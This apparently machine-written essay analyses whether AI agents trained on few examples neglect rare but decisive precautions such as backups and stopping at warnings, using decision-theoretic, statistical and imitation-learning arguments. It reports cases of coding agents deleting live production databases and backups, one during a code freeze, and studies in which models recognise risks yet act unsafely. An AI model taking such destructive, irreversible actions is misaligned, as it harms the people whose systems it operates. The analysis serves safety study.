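# Do Learners That Need Little Data Neglect Rare but Decisive Precautions?

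## The question and the terms it needs

A data-efficient learner, which may be a person, a robot or a language model, reaches good average performance from few examples. This is usually useful because examples cost money and early mistakes do damage. A precaution is a step that takes a little effort each time and prevents a large loss in a small share of cases, perhaps one in a hundred. Examples include copying a file before overwriting it and stopping at a warning light. A learner that leaves out a precaution will still look competent almost all the time, so good average performance can hide the omission. Researchers in machine learning, statistics and the psychology of risk have evidence on whether learners that need little data tend to drop precautions, and on whether developers make this worse by training AI systems on fewer examples.

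### A backup and a warning

An agent is a program that chooses and carries out actions on its own. Suppose an agent changes live databases and can make a backup before each change, which uses 1 unit. One change in a hundred fails, and the agent then loses 500 units unless it has a backup from which to restore the data. Skipping the backup therefore loses an average of 0.01 × 500 = 5 units per change, compared with the 1 unit used to make it.

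The precaution has a cost c and prevents a loss L. Its need rate p is the share of cases in which it makes the difference. The precaution is worth taking on average when pL is greater than c, or equivalently when p is greater than the break-even rate c/L. For the backup, the break-even rate is 1/500, or 0.2%, and the need rate of 1% is five times as high. An agent that never makes backups falls 4 units per job short of the best it could achieve, and this shortfall is called its regret.

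Meteorologists have long used the same arithmetic to decide when a forecast justifies acting. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traces the model to 1922 and collects break-even rates from real trades: 3% for drying raisins, between 1% and 12% for loading extra fuel onto aircraft, and 12.5% for gritting winter roads. A 1% chance of ice would therefore not justify gritting, but a 1% chance of failure easily justifies a backup because the backup costs so little compared with the loss. Richardson points out that the model counts only long-run average expense. An owner whom a single loss of 500 would ruin therefore has reason to make backups even when the need rate is below 0.2%.

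The backup is a standing precaution. Nothing shows beforehand which change will fail, so the agent has to back up before every change or accept the risk every time. Now suppose a warning appears in 1% of jobs, and that carrying on after it costs 500 units while stopping costs 1. Stopping is then a triggered precaution, which the agent takes only when it sees a sign of danger. Ignoring every warning again costs 5 units per job on average, but obeying every warning costs only 0.01, because the agent stops in just one job in 100. The European forecasting centre ECMWF marks the upper limit of a forecast's value with an imaginary oracle that lets people protect themselves only when bad weather is really coming. A reliable warning likewise lets the agent protect the database only when it is in danger. Even if only one warning in a hundred were right, the chance of loss after a warning would be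 1%, which is above the break-even point of 0.2%, so the agent should still stop.

Agents already do this kind of work, and some have done it badly. Fortune (2025) reported that an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live company database during a code freeze, when nobody should change the running system. The freeze was a visible sign, so holding back was a triggered precaution. The OECD (2026), in *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, recorded that a coding agent wiped a rental management platform's database and all its backups, causing a 30-hour outage. That case also shows that the example is simplified, since a backup that the agent can delete prevents no loss. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) lists similar irreversible actions by products from several other vendors.

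### Learning from demonstrations and learning from outcomes

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its action in each situation, such as "make a backup, then run the change". An agent can acquire a policy in two main ways. In imitation learning, developers train the policy to copy demonstrations, recorded examples of the wanted behaviour such as the logs of an experienced database administrator. In reinforcement learning, they train it by rewarding the outcomes of the agent's own actions. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, distinguishes the two by their feedback, which is a reward for what the agent did in reinforcement learning and the gap between the agent's action and the expert's in imitation learning. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) notes that imitation learning often has no reward at all.

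This has a consequence for stakes. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes the aim of behaviour cloning, the plainest form of imitation learning, as choosing the policy π that minimises

E [ D( π_expert(s) ‖ π(s) ) ]

where D measures how far the learner's choice of action in situation s departs from the expert's, and E takes the average over the situations the expert meets. The loss of 500 appears nowhere in this expression. Carrying on past a warning counts no more than an equally large departure over the name of a log file, and if each job contributes one situation, all the warnings together make up 1% of the average.

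What the agent sees depends on whether the precaution is standing or triggered and whether the agent learns from demonstrations or from outcomes.

| | Standing precaution: a backup before every change | Triggered precaution: stopping at a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' demonstrations | The backup appears every time, but without the disaster it prevents. | Stopping appears in about 1 demonstration in 100. A small set may contain none. |
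| Outcomes of the agent's own actions | The backup costs 1 unit in every job and looks wasteful in 99 of 100. | Only a job with a warning tests it. Ignoring the warning then costs 500. |

Ten demonstrations contain ten backups, so an agent that copies experts sees plenty of examples of the standing precaution. But about nine times in ten, they will contain no warning. An agent that learns from its own outcomes faces a different difficulty with backups, because it will usually come out 10 units ahead if it tries ten jobs without them.

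The reward from making backups does not show the agent what they are worth either. In Richardson's model, protective action has the same cost whether or not the bad weather arrives. Likewise, a backup adds 1 unit to the agent's total cost whether it rescued the database or nobody needed it, so a reward based on total cost is identical in both jobs. The agent can discover the backup's worth only by going without one when a change fails, or by using information besides the reward, such as a record that it had to restore the data. Warnings are as rare as failures but much easier to learn from, because the harm from ignoring one follows a sign the agent could see. The agent may go a hundred jobs before it meets a warning, then learn what it means from a single bad experience.

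"Few samples" can thus mean few jobs, few failures or few warnings, and anyone who claims that scarce data lead to neglect has to say which. The table also assumes careful experts. If half of them skip the backup when they are in a hurry, the demonstrations are inconsistent about a standing precaution, however many there are. Careful experts, however, never face a failed change without a backup, so their demonstrations give no guidance for that situation. *Reinforcement Learning* describes the general problem that a cloned policy can match the expert closely in the situations the expert meets and still make large errors once it runs by itself and reaches other situations.

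### Needing little data and having little data

The question is how a learner that does well on ordinary jobs after ten demonstrations handles the rare ones. An untrained network given ten demonstrations also has little data, but it is not efficient, and it will probably fail at backups along with everything else. To show that efficiency itself leads to neglect, an experimenter would have to compare learners that reached the same average performance with different amounts of data, and test whether those that needed less are more likely to drop the precaution.

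A learner can need less data because it makes better use of each sample. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, contrasts methods that use each sample once and discard it with model-based methods, which build an internal model of the environment and use it to work out a policy. The textbook adds that the model's predictions have to be good. An internal model built from fifty uneventful changes may contain no failures, and an agent that plans with it will then find no use for a backup, however thoroughly it plans.

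A learner can also need little data because it starts with good assumptions. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) had a separate group of 120 people play each version of a platform game without instructions. In the ordinary version, players finished in 1.8 minutes and died 3.3 times on average. When the researchers redrew the game so that nothing looked like a ladder, a spike or an enemy, but kept the rules the same, players took about 20 minutes and died 40 times. Much of the players' speed and caution in the ordinary version had come from what they already knew about objects such as ladders and spikes.

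In another version of the game, the researchers drew the enemies and spikes as coins and ice cream. Players then took 6.1 minutes, compared with 4.3 minutes when plain blocks replaced the objects, so a misleading assumption did more harm than a missing one. A learner with good assumptions may back up a database it has never seen fail, while one whose assumptions cover only routine work may learn that work quickly but miss the need for a backup. The dangers in the game were common and a death only restarted it, so the experiment helps explain where efficiency comes from but does not measure the neglect of rare events.

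*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill relative to a system's prior knowledge and experience. Counting examples alone can be badly misleading with modern language models. In *LIMI*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained an agent on only 78 demonstrations, but they started from a model that already scored 45.1% on their main test.

### What would count as underweighting

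An agent underweights a rare event when it acts as if the event were less likely than it is, or less likely than the evidence warrants. The same agent can fail one of these standards and meet the other. Suppose an agent has seen fifty changes without a failure and stops making backups. The true failure rate is 1%, so the agent underweights failure by the first standard. Whether it does so by the second depends on what it had reason to believe at the start. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way of estimating a rate from a short record, adds one imaginary failure and one imaginary success to the count. It gives 1/52, about 1.9%, which is nearly ten times the break-even rate, so an agent that uses this rule should keep making backups. Another agent may have good grounds to expect one failure in 1,000 changes and to give that expectation as much weight as a record of 1,000 changes. After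 the fifty changes without a failure, its estimate is 1/1,050, just under 0.1%. This is below the break-even rate, so the agent's decision to stop making backups is reasonable given its evidence, even though it is wrong given the true rate.

The distinction matters for interpreting experiments with people. When people learn risks from experience, they choose as if rare events were less likely than they are. This may be partly poor inference and partly sound inference from samples that didn't include the rare event.

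The neglect is systematic only if learners consistently err toward too little caution, if it grows as the data shrink, and if it persists across learners. The direction of the errors matters because a small sample can also make an agent too careful. An agent that sees a failure among its first ten changes may estimate the failure rate at about 10% and take too many precautions. Counting only the careless agents will therefore make random error look like bias. The pattern has to persist across learners because a pattern in one model may result from how its developers trained it.

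Of these requirements, the most useful for separating the possible causes is that the neglect must grow as the data shrink. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) sorts accidents by where the design went wrong. A wrong objective leads to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". A correct objective can still lead to harm if the designer can check it only occasionally, or if the system learns from too few or badly chosen examples. An agent whose reward counts speed and omits lost data has a wrong objective, so it will drop the backup after a million jobs as readily as after ten. It may even know the failure rate exactly and still behave as if it underweighted the risk.

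A third possible cause does not fit clearly into that scheme. Many learners have a simplicity preference, a tendency to choose the rule that takes the least information to describe when several fit about equally well. "Run the change" is shorter than "run the change unless a warning appears", and the two rules may differ in only one job out of a hundred. More data can overcome this preference by giving more weight to the difference in fit, but the learner may neglect a warning that was in its examples all along.

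### Where a precaution can drop out

An agent that continues past a warning may never have seen one in training. Or the training data may have included warnings, but the policy did not encode them, perhaps because a shorter rule fitted almost as well. The agent may also have learned to stop, then forgotten after further training on routine jobs without warnings. Finally, it may know that it should stop but carry on anyway. The outcome, a deleted database, is the same in all four cases. To tell them apart, an investigator would need to search the training data, test the agent right after it learns the step, test it again after later training, and ask it about the danger separately from watching it work.

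Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, made that last comparison with nine language models, using 328 situations in which an agent had earlier done something risky. The models recognised the danger more than 98% of the time when asked about a short description of the situation and the action, and 78.2% of the time on average when shown the full record of the earlier agent's steps. When put in the agent's place just before the risky step, they acted safely in only 13.3% of cases. Every situation was risky, so a model inclined to answer "yes" would do well on the questions, and the low rate of safe action applies to hard cases, not ordinary work. But the models evidently had much of the knowledge they failed to act on, because safety instructions alone raised one model's rate of safe action from 18.3% to 55.2%, and adding a checker that ran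 on the same underlying model raised it to 79.6%.

Newer models show a smaller version of the problem. In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) stopped recorded tasks at a critical moment and had 20 models write their next thought and action. When carrying out the request as given would cause harm, leading models acted unsafely in 27% to 40% of cases. Models that described the risk in their reasoning generally acted more safely, but one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, still acted unsafely about half the time after spelling out the consequences. The most common path to an unsafe action began with reasoning that did not mention the risk. A model that does not mention a danger may still have learned about it in general, so this result alone does not show whether the knowledge was missing or unused.

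The gap between knowing and doing also appears in tasks unrelated to safety. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), a language model had to choose repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs, following a standard rule for when to try less familiar ones. Its written reasoning identified the right option 89% of the time, but it chose that option less often. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) attributes some failures in simple grid worlds to the step from available information to action, but cautions that its measurements cannot identify the cause of each failure. Tang et al. and Shang et al. compared finished models without varying the amount of training data. Their results show that an agent can fail to take a precaution it knows about, but not whether learning from fewer examples makes that failure more likely.

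## Theory: what a small sample shows about a rare need

A learner with few examples may never meet the case that makes a precaution worthwhile. The chance of this is easy to calculate. If the need arises in a share p of cases, one random case lacks it with probability 1 − p. The probabilities of independent cases multiply, so n of them contain no instance of the need with probability

(1 − p)^n

At a need rate of 1%, as in the database example, the chance of seeing no instance is 82% for 20 cases, 46% for 78 and 5% for 300. A sample needs at least 69 cases to be more likely than not to include an instance. Erev's *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems* applies the same formula to events with a 5% chance, which most samples of 13 or fewer miss. The paper uses this to explain why people who rely on small samples of their experience neglect rare risks.

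For a triggered precaution, the cases are demonstrations and an instance is a warning. Careful experts demonstrate standing precautions such as backups every time, so for these the formula matters only to an agent that uses a record of failures to decide whether backups are worth making. For that agent, the cases are logged past changes and an instance is a change that failed.

### Why most learners guess too low

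Suppose the true failure rate is 1%, and many learners each see 20 past changes and estimate the rate as the share that failed. About 82% of them see no failure and estimate zero. Another 17% see one failure and estimate 5%, and just under 2% see two or more and estimate at least 10%. The estimates average exactly 1%, but no learner arrives at that figure, because 20 cases can only yield multiples of 5%, and the typical learner concludes that there is no risk.

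The learners' errors cancel in the average estimate but still worsen the average result. A backup is worth making whenever the failure rate is above 0.2%. Learners that estimate zero stop making backups and fall 4 units per job short of the best they could do. Learners that estimate 5% rightly make backups, but their overestimate gains them nothing extra to offset the others' losses. The average shortfall across all learners is therefore about 3.3 units per job.

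If the break-even rate were higher, the harm would come from overestimates. Richardson gives a break-even rate of 3% for drying raisins. At that rate, a precaution with a need rate of 1% is not worth taking, but the 18% of learners that happened to see an instance of the need would take it anyway.

The skew fades as the expected number of instances, np, grows. After 300 changes, about 42% of learners estimate a need rate below 1% and 35% estimate one above it, and only the 5% that saw no failure drop the backup. Twenty cases are therefore very few when the need rate is 1%, though plenty when it is 30%.

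### The same data, different estimates

Now take an agent whose log shows 78 changes and no failures. If it copies frequencies, it estimates the failure rate at 0/78, or zero, and drops the backup. A Bayesian agent starts instead from a prior, which spreads its belief over the possible failure rates, and revises that belief as cases come in. Fudenberg, He and Imhof (2017), in *Bayesian posteriors for arbitrarily rare events*, give the resulting estimate for a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely at the start. After X failures in n cases it is

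(X + 1) / (n + 2)

which is Laplace's rule of succession again. With no failures in 78 changes, the estimate is 1/80, or 1.25%. Skipping the backup then has an expected loss of 6.25 units, against 1 unit for making it, so the Bayesian agent keeps the backup.

The two agents had identical data, so scarce data alone do not produce neglect. The first agent erred because it assumed that anything absent from its sample was impossible. The Bayesian agent would drop the backup only after 499 changes without a failure, and a system with a true failure rate of 1% would go that long without one less than 1% of the time.

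The uniform prior is a strange starting point, however, since it implies an average failure rate of 50% before the first change. A more general family of priors adds *a* imaginary failures and *b* imaginary successes to the agent's real record, where *a* and *b* need not be whole numbers. The estimate becomes (*X* + *a*)/(*n* + *a* + *b*). The table applies several of these priors to the same 78 changes without a failure.

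| Prior belief about the failure rate | Estimate before any data | Estimate after 78 changes without a failure | Backup (break-even 0.2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform: a = 1, b = 1 | 50% | 1.25% | Keep |
| Half an imaginary failure and half a success | 50% | 0.63% | Keep |
| 1%, with the weight of 100 cases | 1% | 0.56% | Keep |
| 1%, with the weight of 10 cases | 1% | 0.11% | Drop |
| 0.1%, with the weight of 1,000 cases | 0.1% | 0.09% | Drop |
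| Even chance that failure is impossible, otherwise uniform | 25% | 0.016% | Drop |

The Bayesian agent's caution therefore depends heavily on its prior. Even an agent that starts with exactly the right rate, 1%, drops the backup if it gives that prior too little weight. To keep the backup after 78 uneventful changes, it must give the prior as much weight as about 20 observed cases.

The last row shows how badly a belief in zero risk can distort the estimate. If failure is impossible, 78 successes in a row are certain. Under the uniform prior, their probability is only 1/79. An agent that starts with even odds between the two therefore ends up, after seeing the log, with odds of 79 to 1 that there is no risk. It multiplies the remaining 1/80 chance of some risk by the 1.25% chance of failure it would estimate in that case, and gets 1/6,400. Few database administrators would say that a change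 cannot fail, but a learner that prefers rules with a short description may in effect start from that belief.

The prior matters this much because 78 cases carry little information about a rate near 1%. A system that fails 1% of the time has a 46% chance of making 78 changes without a failure, and one that fails 0.1% of the time has a 92% chance. A clean log is therefore only twice as likely at the lower rate, although the backup is worth making only at the higher one. An agent that had thought the two rates equally likely would now estimate a failure rate of about 0.4% and keep the backup.

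Fudenberg and his co-authors worked out how much data it takes to overcome the prior. They assume that the prior gives some weight to every rate p between 0 and 1, and that this weight changes like a power of p near 0 and of 1 − p near 1, as it does with imaginary failures and successes. The estimate is then close to the true rate, with high probability, once the expected number of failures, np, exceeds a threshold. The threshold depends on the prior and the accuracy wanted, but not on how rare failures are, and no weaker condition on the sample size is enough. For the uniform prior, they show that 2,000 expected failures are enough to put the estimate within 10% of the true rate at least 90% of the time. At a need rate of 1%, that means 200,000 changes, though the smallest sufficient number is lower. A log of 78 changes has 0.78 expected failures at the same rate.

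The agent does not need an accurate estimate to make the right choice. The true failure rate is five times the break-even rate, so even an estimate of one quarter the true rate would justify the backup.

Priors can also make an agent too careful. Fudenberg and colleagues give the example of a prior over the rate p with density proportional to e^(−1/p), which gives almost no probability to rates near zero. An agent with this prior needs an amount of data that grows with 1/p² before it accepts that a risk is small, and until then it takes precautions that aren't worth taking.

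### Dangers of many kinds

Real systems have more than one kind of warning, and the number of kinds matters as much as their total frequency. The missing mass of a sample is the total probability of all the situations that never occurred in it. If a single kind of warning appears in 1% of jobs, the missing mass after 300 random jobs is 0.05% on average, because the warning is absent from only 5% of such samples. If there are instead 100 kinds, each appearing in one job in 10,000, together they still appear in 1% of jobs, but the average missing mass is 0.97% after 300 jobs and still 0.37% after 10,000.

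A learner that has to see each warning before it can respond to it would need an enormous number of demonstrations here, while one that already recognises warnings in general, perhaps from their wording, needs far fewer because it treats them all as one kind.

I. J. Good and Alan Turing devised a way to estimate the missing mass from the sample itself, which Good published in 1953. The Good-Turing estimate is the number of situations that occurred exactly once, divided by the number of cases. It works because, if each case is removed in turn and compared with the rest, only the situations that occurred once would be new. If five situations occur exactly once in a log of 78 jobs, the chance that the next job brings a new situation is about 5/78, or 6.4%. On average, the estimate equals the missing mass of a sample with one fewer case, so its bias is small.

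The Good-Turing estimate can still be badly wrong for a particular sample. Suppose there is only one kind of warning, it appears in 1% of jobs, and the ordinary jobs are all alike. In 46% of samples of 78 jobs, the warning never appears and nothing else appears exactly once, so the estimate is zero although the missing mass is 1%. In another 36%, the warning appears exactly once, so the estimate is 1.3% although nothing is missing.

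*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) proves that Good-Turing's worst-case mean squared error lies between 0.6080/n and 0.6179/n. For 78 cases, that means a typical error of about 9 percentage points in the worst case, which is far too coarse for a need rate of 1%. Reducing this error to 1 percentage point takes about 6,200 cases. A better formula would probably not help much, since *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) shows that Good-Turing already improves at nearly the best possible rate when the probabilities of rare situations tail off in a regular way. Good-Turing is therefore most useful for noticing that a sample has left out many different things, but it cannot show whether any of them are dangerous.

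### How errors add up over a long job

When a cloned policy meets situations its expert did not, its errors can compound over a job of many steps. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the upper bound on the policy's losses then grows with the square of the horizon H, the number of steps in the job.

Let ε be the chance that the agent's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the situations the expert meets. If this chance is the same at every step, the first error comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). In the worst case, the agent never recovers and loses all the reward from that step on, which is at most H − t + 1 in a job of H steps worth at most 1 point each. Weighting these losses by their probabilities and adding them up gives an expected loss of at most H²ε. In a job of 50 steps with an error rate of 0.1%, that limit is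 2.5 points out of 50. If each error instead lost the agent 1 point and had no further effect, the expected loss would be only 0.05 points.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that some problems do produce losses that grow with H². They also show that the total loss is at most uHε if one wrong action loses at most u points when the expert takes over afterwards, and if ε now refers to the situations the agent itself reaches. A car that drifts slightly out of its lane can steer back, so u is small. A deleted database may be impossible to recover, so u can be as large as the value of the whole job, and the improvement over H² growth disappears.

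The same authors proposed a training method called DAgger. The agent attempts the task, the expert supplies the correct action for each situation the agent reached, and the developers retrain the agent on all the data collected so far. This gives the agent examples of how to recover from its own mistakes. But DAgger does not make a warning more frequent if the warning comes from outside and appears in 1% of jobs whatever the agent does.

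### From error rates to numbers of demonstrations

The H²ε bound takes the error rate ε as given. In *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) ask how small that rate can be after N demonstrations. They assume a finite number S of situations, a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and a learner that never sees the rewards. They also assume that nothing learned in one situation carries over to another. In the simplest version, the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, so the learner makes no errors in situations where it has seen the expert act, and all its errors come from the missing mass.

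A situation with probability q adds q(1 − q)^N to the average missing mass. Common situations add little because a sample hardly ever omits them, and extremely rare ones add little because they hardly ever arise. The contribution is greatest when q is 1/(N + 1). Each situation adds at most about 4/(9N), so all of them together add at most about 4S/(9N). Multiplying by H² for compounding gives an average shortfall on the order of

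S H² / N

With 78 demonstrations, situations with a probability of 1/79, or about 1.3%, do the most harm to the average. A need rate of 1% is thus close to the worst possible for a training set of that size. With 10,000 demonstrations, situations that arise about once in 10,000 steps would do the most harm.

Rajaraman and colleagues used this fact to prove that no learning method can do better in general. They constructed a task in which many situations each have a probability of 1/(N + 1). The learner must guess in any situation it has not seen, and a wrong action ends all further reward. Letting the learner question the expert during the task does not help in the worst case, because the learner finds out nothing more after a fatal error. It does better if it knows in advance how the environment responds to each action. With that knowledge and an expert that acts consistently, the researchers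 found a method whose shortfall grows with H^1.5 instead of H².

### When the length of the job stops mattering

Foster and colleagues showed in 2024 that the penalty for long jobs can disappear. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) summarises the conditions. The total harm from errors over a job has to stay within a fixed limit however many steps the job takes, and the policy has to share its parameters across steps instead of using a separate rule for each. The learner also has to train on log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives the expert's action. The log losses in a demonstration sum to the negative logarithm of the probability of the whole sequence of expert actions, so the analysis can treat each demonstration as one sample, however long it is.

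A counting argument gives the same kind of result for an expert that acts consistently, and it uses the no-instance formula again. Suppose the learner chooses among M candidate policies, including the expert's own, and picks any one that agrees with every demonstration. A candidate that departs from the expert in a share δ of jobs agrees with all n demonstrations with probability (1 − δ)^n. The chance that at least one such candidate agrees with them all is at most M(1 − δ)^n, which falls to 5% once n reaches about (ln M + 3)/δ. If the chosen policy departs from the expert in less than a share δ of jobs, it loses, on average, less than δ times the maximum value of a job.

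This argument does not involve the number of steps, H, which matters only if longer jobs are worth more or require more candidate policies. When each step is worth up to 1 point, the bound becomes proportional to H log M / n, as *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) states. If the policy also has a separate rule for every step, log M grows in proportion to H, and the bound again grows with H², as in the work of Rajaraman and colleagues. For experts that act partly at random, the general bound is H times the square root of (log M / n), so four times as many demonstrations only halve it.

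Rare needs still take more demonstrations to learn. A policy that ignores a warning seen in 1% of jobs departs from the expert in 1% of jobs, however many steps each job takes. If that policy is the only rival to the expert's, 300 demonstrations give a 95% chance of ruling it out. With 1,000 candidate policies, the counting argument needs about 990 demonstrations to guarantee the same chance.

The argument also assumes that the demonstrations show what the expert meant to do. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) considers experts whose actions contain random noise, and proves that a learner with only recorded demonstrations faces an exponential dependence on the horizon in the worst case. The paper's upper bound contains the factor 1/(1 − η)^(H+2), where η is the noise rate and H is the horizon. Over 50 steps, this factor is about 14 for a noise rate of 5% and about 240 for a noise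 rate of 10%.

### How a good average can hide a missed warning

These bounds limit the average error rate, which can be low even when an agent mishandles the one case that decides the outcome. Suppose each job has a single step, 1% of jobs contain a warning, and agents carry on whenever they meet an unfamiliar sign. After 78 random demonstrations each, about 46% of agents have never seen a warning and ignore every one they meet. The other 54% have seen at least one and make no errors if they copy the expert faithfully. The average error rate is therefore 1% × 46%, or just under 0.5%.

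Rescaling the rewards makes the problem even harder to see. The theory requires the worst loss at a step to count as 1 point, so a loss of 500 units becomes 1 point and the 1-unit loss from stopping becomes 0.002 points. An agent that ignores every warning has an average shortfall of about 0.01 points per job. This equals 5 units, or 500 times the average loss from obeying the warnings, but it looks negligible in points. The mathematics is correct, and a developer who multiplied the bound by 500 would see the danger, but one who checked only the share of actions that match the expert's would see 99% agreement.

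Much also depends on what the agent does in unfamiliar situations, where the demonstrations don't show how to act. Rajaraman and colleagues allow their basic learner to do anything there. An agent that stopped and asked for help at every unfamiliar sign would obey the warning even if it had never seen one in training. But it would also often interrupt harmless work if its training set had left out many ordinary situations.

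### Examples that somebody chose

The no-instance formula applies to random samples, but developers often choose their demonstrations. Xiao and colleagues deliberately selected the 78 used in *LIMI*, so the 46% figure does not measure how likely they were to lack a particular warning. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other AI systems that act in the physical world, stresses that low imitation error does not guarantee success in use, which depends on whether the demonstrations cover the situations the system meets. A curator can arrange that coverage directly. Including one demonstration of stopping at a warning among 77 routine ones reduces the chance of having no instance from 46% to zero, although one example may not be enough for the agent to learn the rule.

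A curator can also make the omission certain. A filter that keeps only completed jobs will discard a job that ended at a warning, because it looks unfinished, and collecting more data through the same filter will not recover it. Training on only part of each job can have a similar effect. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) analyses how much of each recorded job to use when training agents that work through a computer's command line. Performance improved as training covered more of each job, but the gains diminished beyond an intermediate length. If developers stop at that length to save effort, they may leave out a precaution that comes late in the job, such as checking a backup before deleting the original.

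Choosing examples also changes what an agent can infer from them. If a curator puts ten warnings among 78 demonstrations, an agent that copies frequencies will estimate that warnings appear in 13% of jobs. This doesn't matter for a triggered precaution, because the agent only has to learn what to do when it sees the sign. But it could mislead an agent that uses the same set to decide whether a standing precaution is worthwhile.

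The curator can also include only dangers that somebody has thought of. The Good-Turing estimate cannot account for the others, because it requires a random sample and the curator's examples are chosen deliberately. Even if developers train the agent on a small set of chosen examples, they still need a random log of ordinary work to find out how often unforeseen situations arise.

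## Theory: when a learner settles for a simpler rule

An agent may fail to learn to stop at warnings even when its training set contains a demonstration of an expert doing so. That single demonstration could be a mistake, and the rule "run the change" already fits all the others. The learner has to decide whether a slightly better fit justifies a longer rule. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) measures both fit and rule length in bits, so it is possible to calculate how much data is needed before the longer rule is preferred.

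### The cost of a rule and the cost of its mistakes

Suppose an administrator wants to send a colleague the experts' recorded actions in as few bits as possible, and the colleague already knows the situations. She can send a rule that predicts the actions, followed by the corrections the colleague needs wherever the rule predicts badly. The length of the whole message is

L(rule) + Σ −log₂ P(expert's action)

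where L(rule) is the rule's description length and P is the probability the rule gave to what the expert did. An action costs nothing if the rule was certain of it, 1 bit if the rule gave it a probability of one half, and 10 bits if the rule gave it 1/1,024. A learner that follows the minimum description length principle picks the rule with the shortest total message.

The rule's own length is a fixed cost, while the cost of its mistakes grows with the number of demonstrations, N. If a longer rule takes ΔL extra bits to state and saves d bits per demonstration on average, the two messages are equally long at

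N* = ΔL / d

With fewer demonstrations than this switch point, the learner prefers the shorter rule. With more, it prefers the longer one.

Suppose the database agent's shorter rule is "run the change", and that it gives stopping a probability of 1/1,024. Adding "unless a warning appears" takes, say, 40 bits and saves 10 bits whenever an expert stops. Experts stop in 1% of jobs, so the exception saves 0.1 bits per demonstration on average, and the switch point is 40/0.1 = 400 demonstrations. An instruction to make a backup, also 40 bits long, saves 10 bits in every demonstration, so its switch point is four. The 40 and 10 bits are illustrative, but whatever their values, an exception that applies in 1% of cases needs 100 times as many demonstrations as a standing precaution with the same length and the same saving per use.

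The calculation slightly favours the exception, because a short rule could assign every job a 1% chance of a stop, which would make each stop less surprising. The exception would then save only 0.08 bits per demonstration, and the switch point would be about 500 demonstrations. An agent following this random rule would stop as often as the experts overall, but would continue after 99% of warnings.

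### How many warnings it takes

Each warning saves 10 bits, so it takes four to offset the 40 bits that the exception adds, however rare warnings are. A set of 400 demonstrations contains four warnings on average. Of all random sets of 78 demonstrations, 54% contain at least one warning, but only 0.8% contain at least four. A learner with this simplicity preference would therefore nearly always ignore warnings after 78 demonstrations, and in more than half of all cases it would do so even though its data included at least one.

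A curator who wants the agent to learn the exception would have to include at least five warnings, because with four the two rules tie. The number of routine demonstrations makes no difference in this model, because both rules predict routine jobs equally well.

Description length also expresses a prior. An extra 40 bits means the learner starts with odds of 2⁴⁰ to 1, about a trillion to one, against the exception. Each demonstration of stopping divides those odds by 1,024, so four demonstrations make them even.

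The odds against any single exception are this long because the learner has to spread its belief over an enormous number of possible exceptions, most of them useless. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) argues for preferring short rules on the grounds that at most 2^k rules can be described in k bits or less. That allows at most 1,024 rules of up to 10 bits. If each wrong rule has an even chance of predicting any one example correctly, the expected number that predict 20 examples correctly by luck is at most 0.001. A short rule that fits is therefore probably right, whereas a great many 50-bit rules would fit 20 examples by chance. The preference for short rules lets a learner generalise from few examples, but it also makes the learner slow to accept exceptions.

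A language model pretrained on many manuals already has a concept of a warning, so the exception may add only 5 bits to the rule. The switch point then falls to 50 demonstrations, and a single warning, worth 10 bits, is enough to justify the exception. The main remaining danger is that the sample contains no warning, which has probability (1 − p)^n. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining shortens good rules in this way, but they trained all their networks from random weights. Pretraining could also make the precaution harder to learn if the pretraining data were mostly logs in which people clicked past warnings, because the switch point depends on the difference in length between the two rules.

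Two learners can learn ordinary jobs from equally little data and still treat warnings differently. One that relies on a strong general preference for short rules will tend to drop the exception a warning describes, while one whose earlier training has made that exception simple to encode may learn it from a single example.

### Imitation loss measures surprise, not stakes

Neither behaviour cloning nor these calculations weight errors by their consequences. *Physical AI* notes that when the policy gives probabilities to actions, the training objective is log loss. The average log loss is the average number of bits needed for the corrections in the administrator's message. Leaving out an action that the experts took therefore adds the same number of bits whether the omission loses the company 1 unit or 500.

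The table applies the formula to several habits an agent might copy. All the figures are illustrative.

| Habit in the demonstrations | Loss if the agent omits it | Extra bits for the rule | Bits saved per demonstration | Switch point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup before every change | 500 units in 1% of jobs | 40 | 10 | 4 |
| Special name for log files in 5% of jobs | None | 40 | 0.5 | 80 |
| Stopping at a warning in 1% of jobs | 500 units each time | 40 | 0.1 | 400 |
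| Adding a comment in 1% of jobs | 1 unit each time | 40 | 0.1 | 400 |
| Stopping at a warning, after pretraining | 500 units each time | 5 | 0.1 | 50 |

An agent trained on 100 demonstrations would learn the naming convention for log files before it learned to stop at warnings, because the convention comes up more often. It would learn to make backups almost immediately, although the objective contains no information about why backups matter.

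Developers can make a learner account for the stakes by giving some examples more weight. If each warning counted ten times, it would be worth 100 bits instead of 10, and the switch point would fall from 400 to 40. To do this, developers need to know which moments matter. In *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026) estimated this for robots by training an adversary to disturb a robot's actions slightly and make it fail. A moment is critical if a small disturbance at that point sharply raises the chance of failure. One such moment came just before a robot gripped a hammer, when a slight misalignment could make it drop the hammer later.

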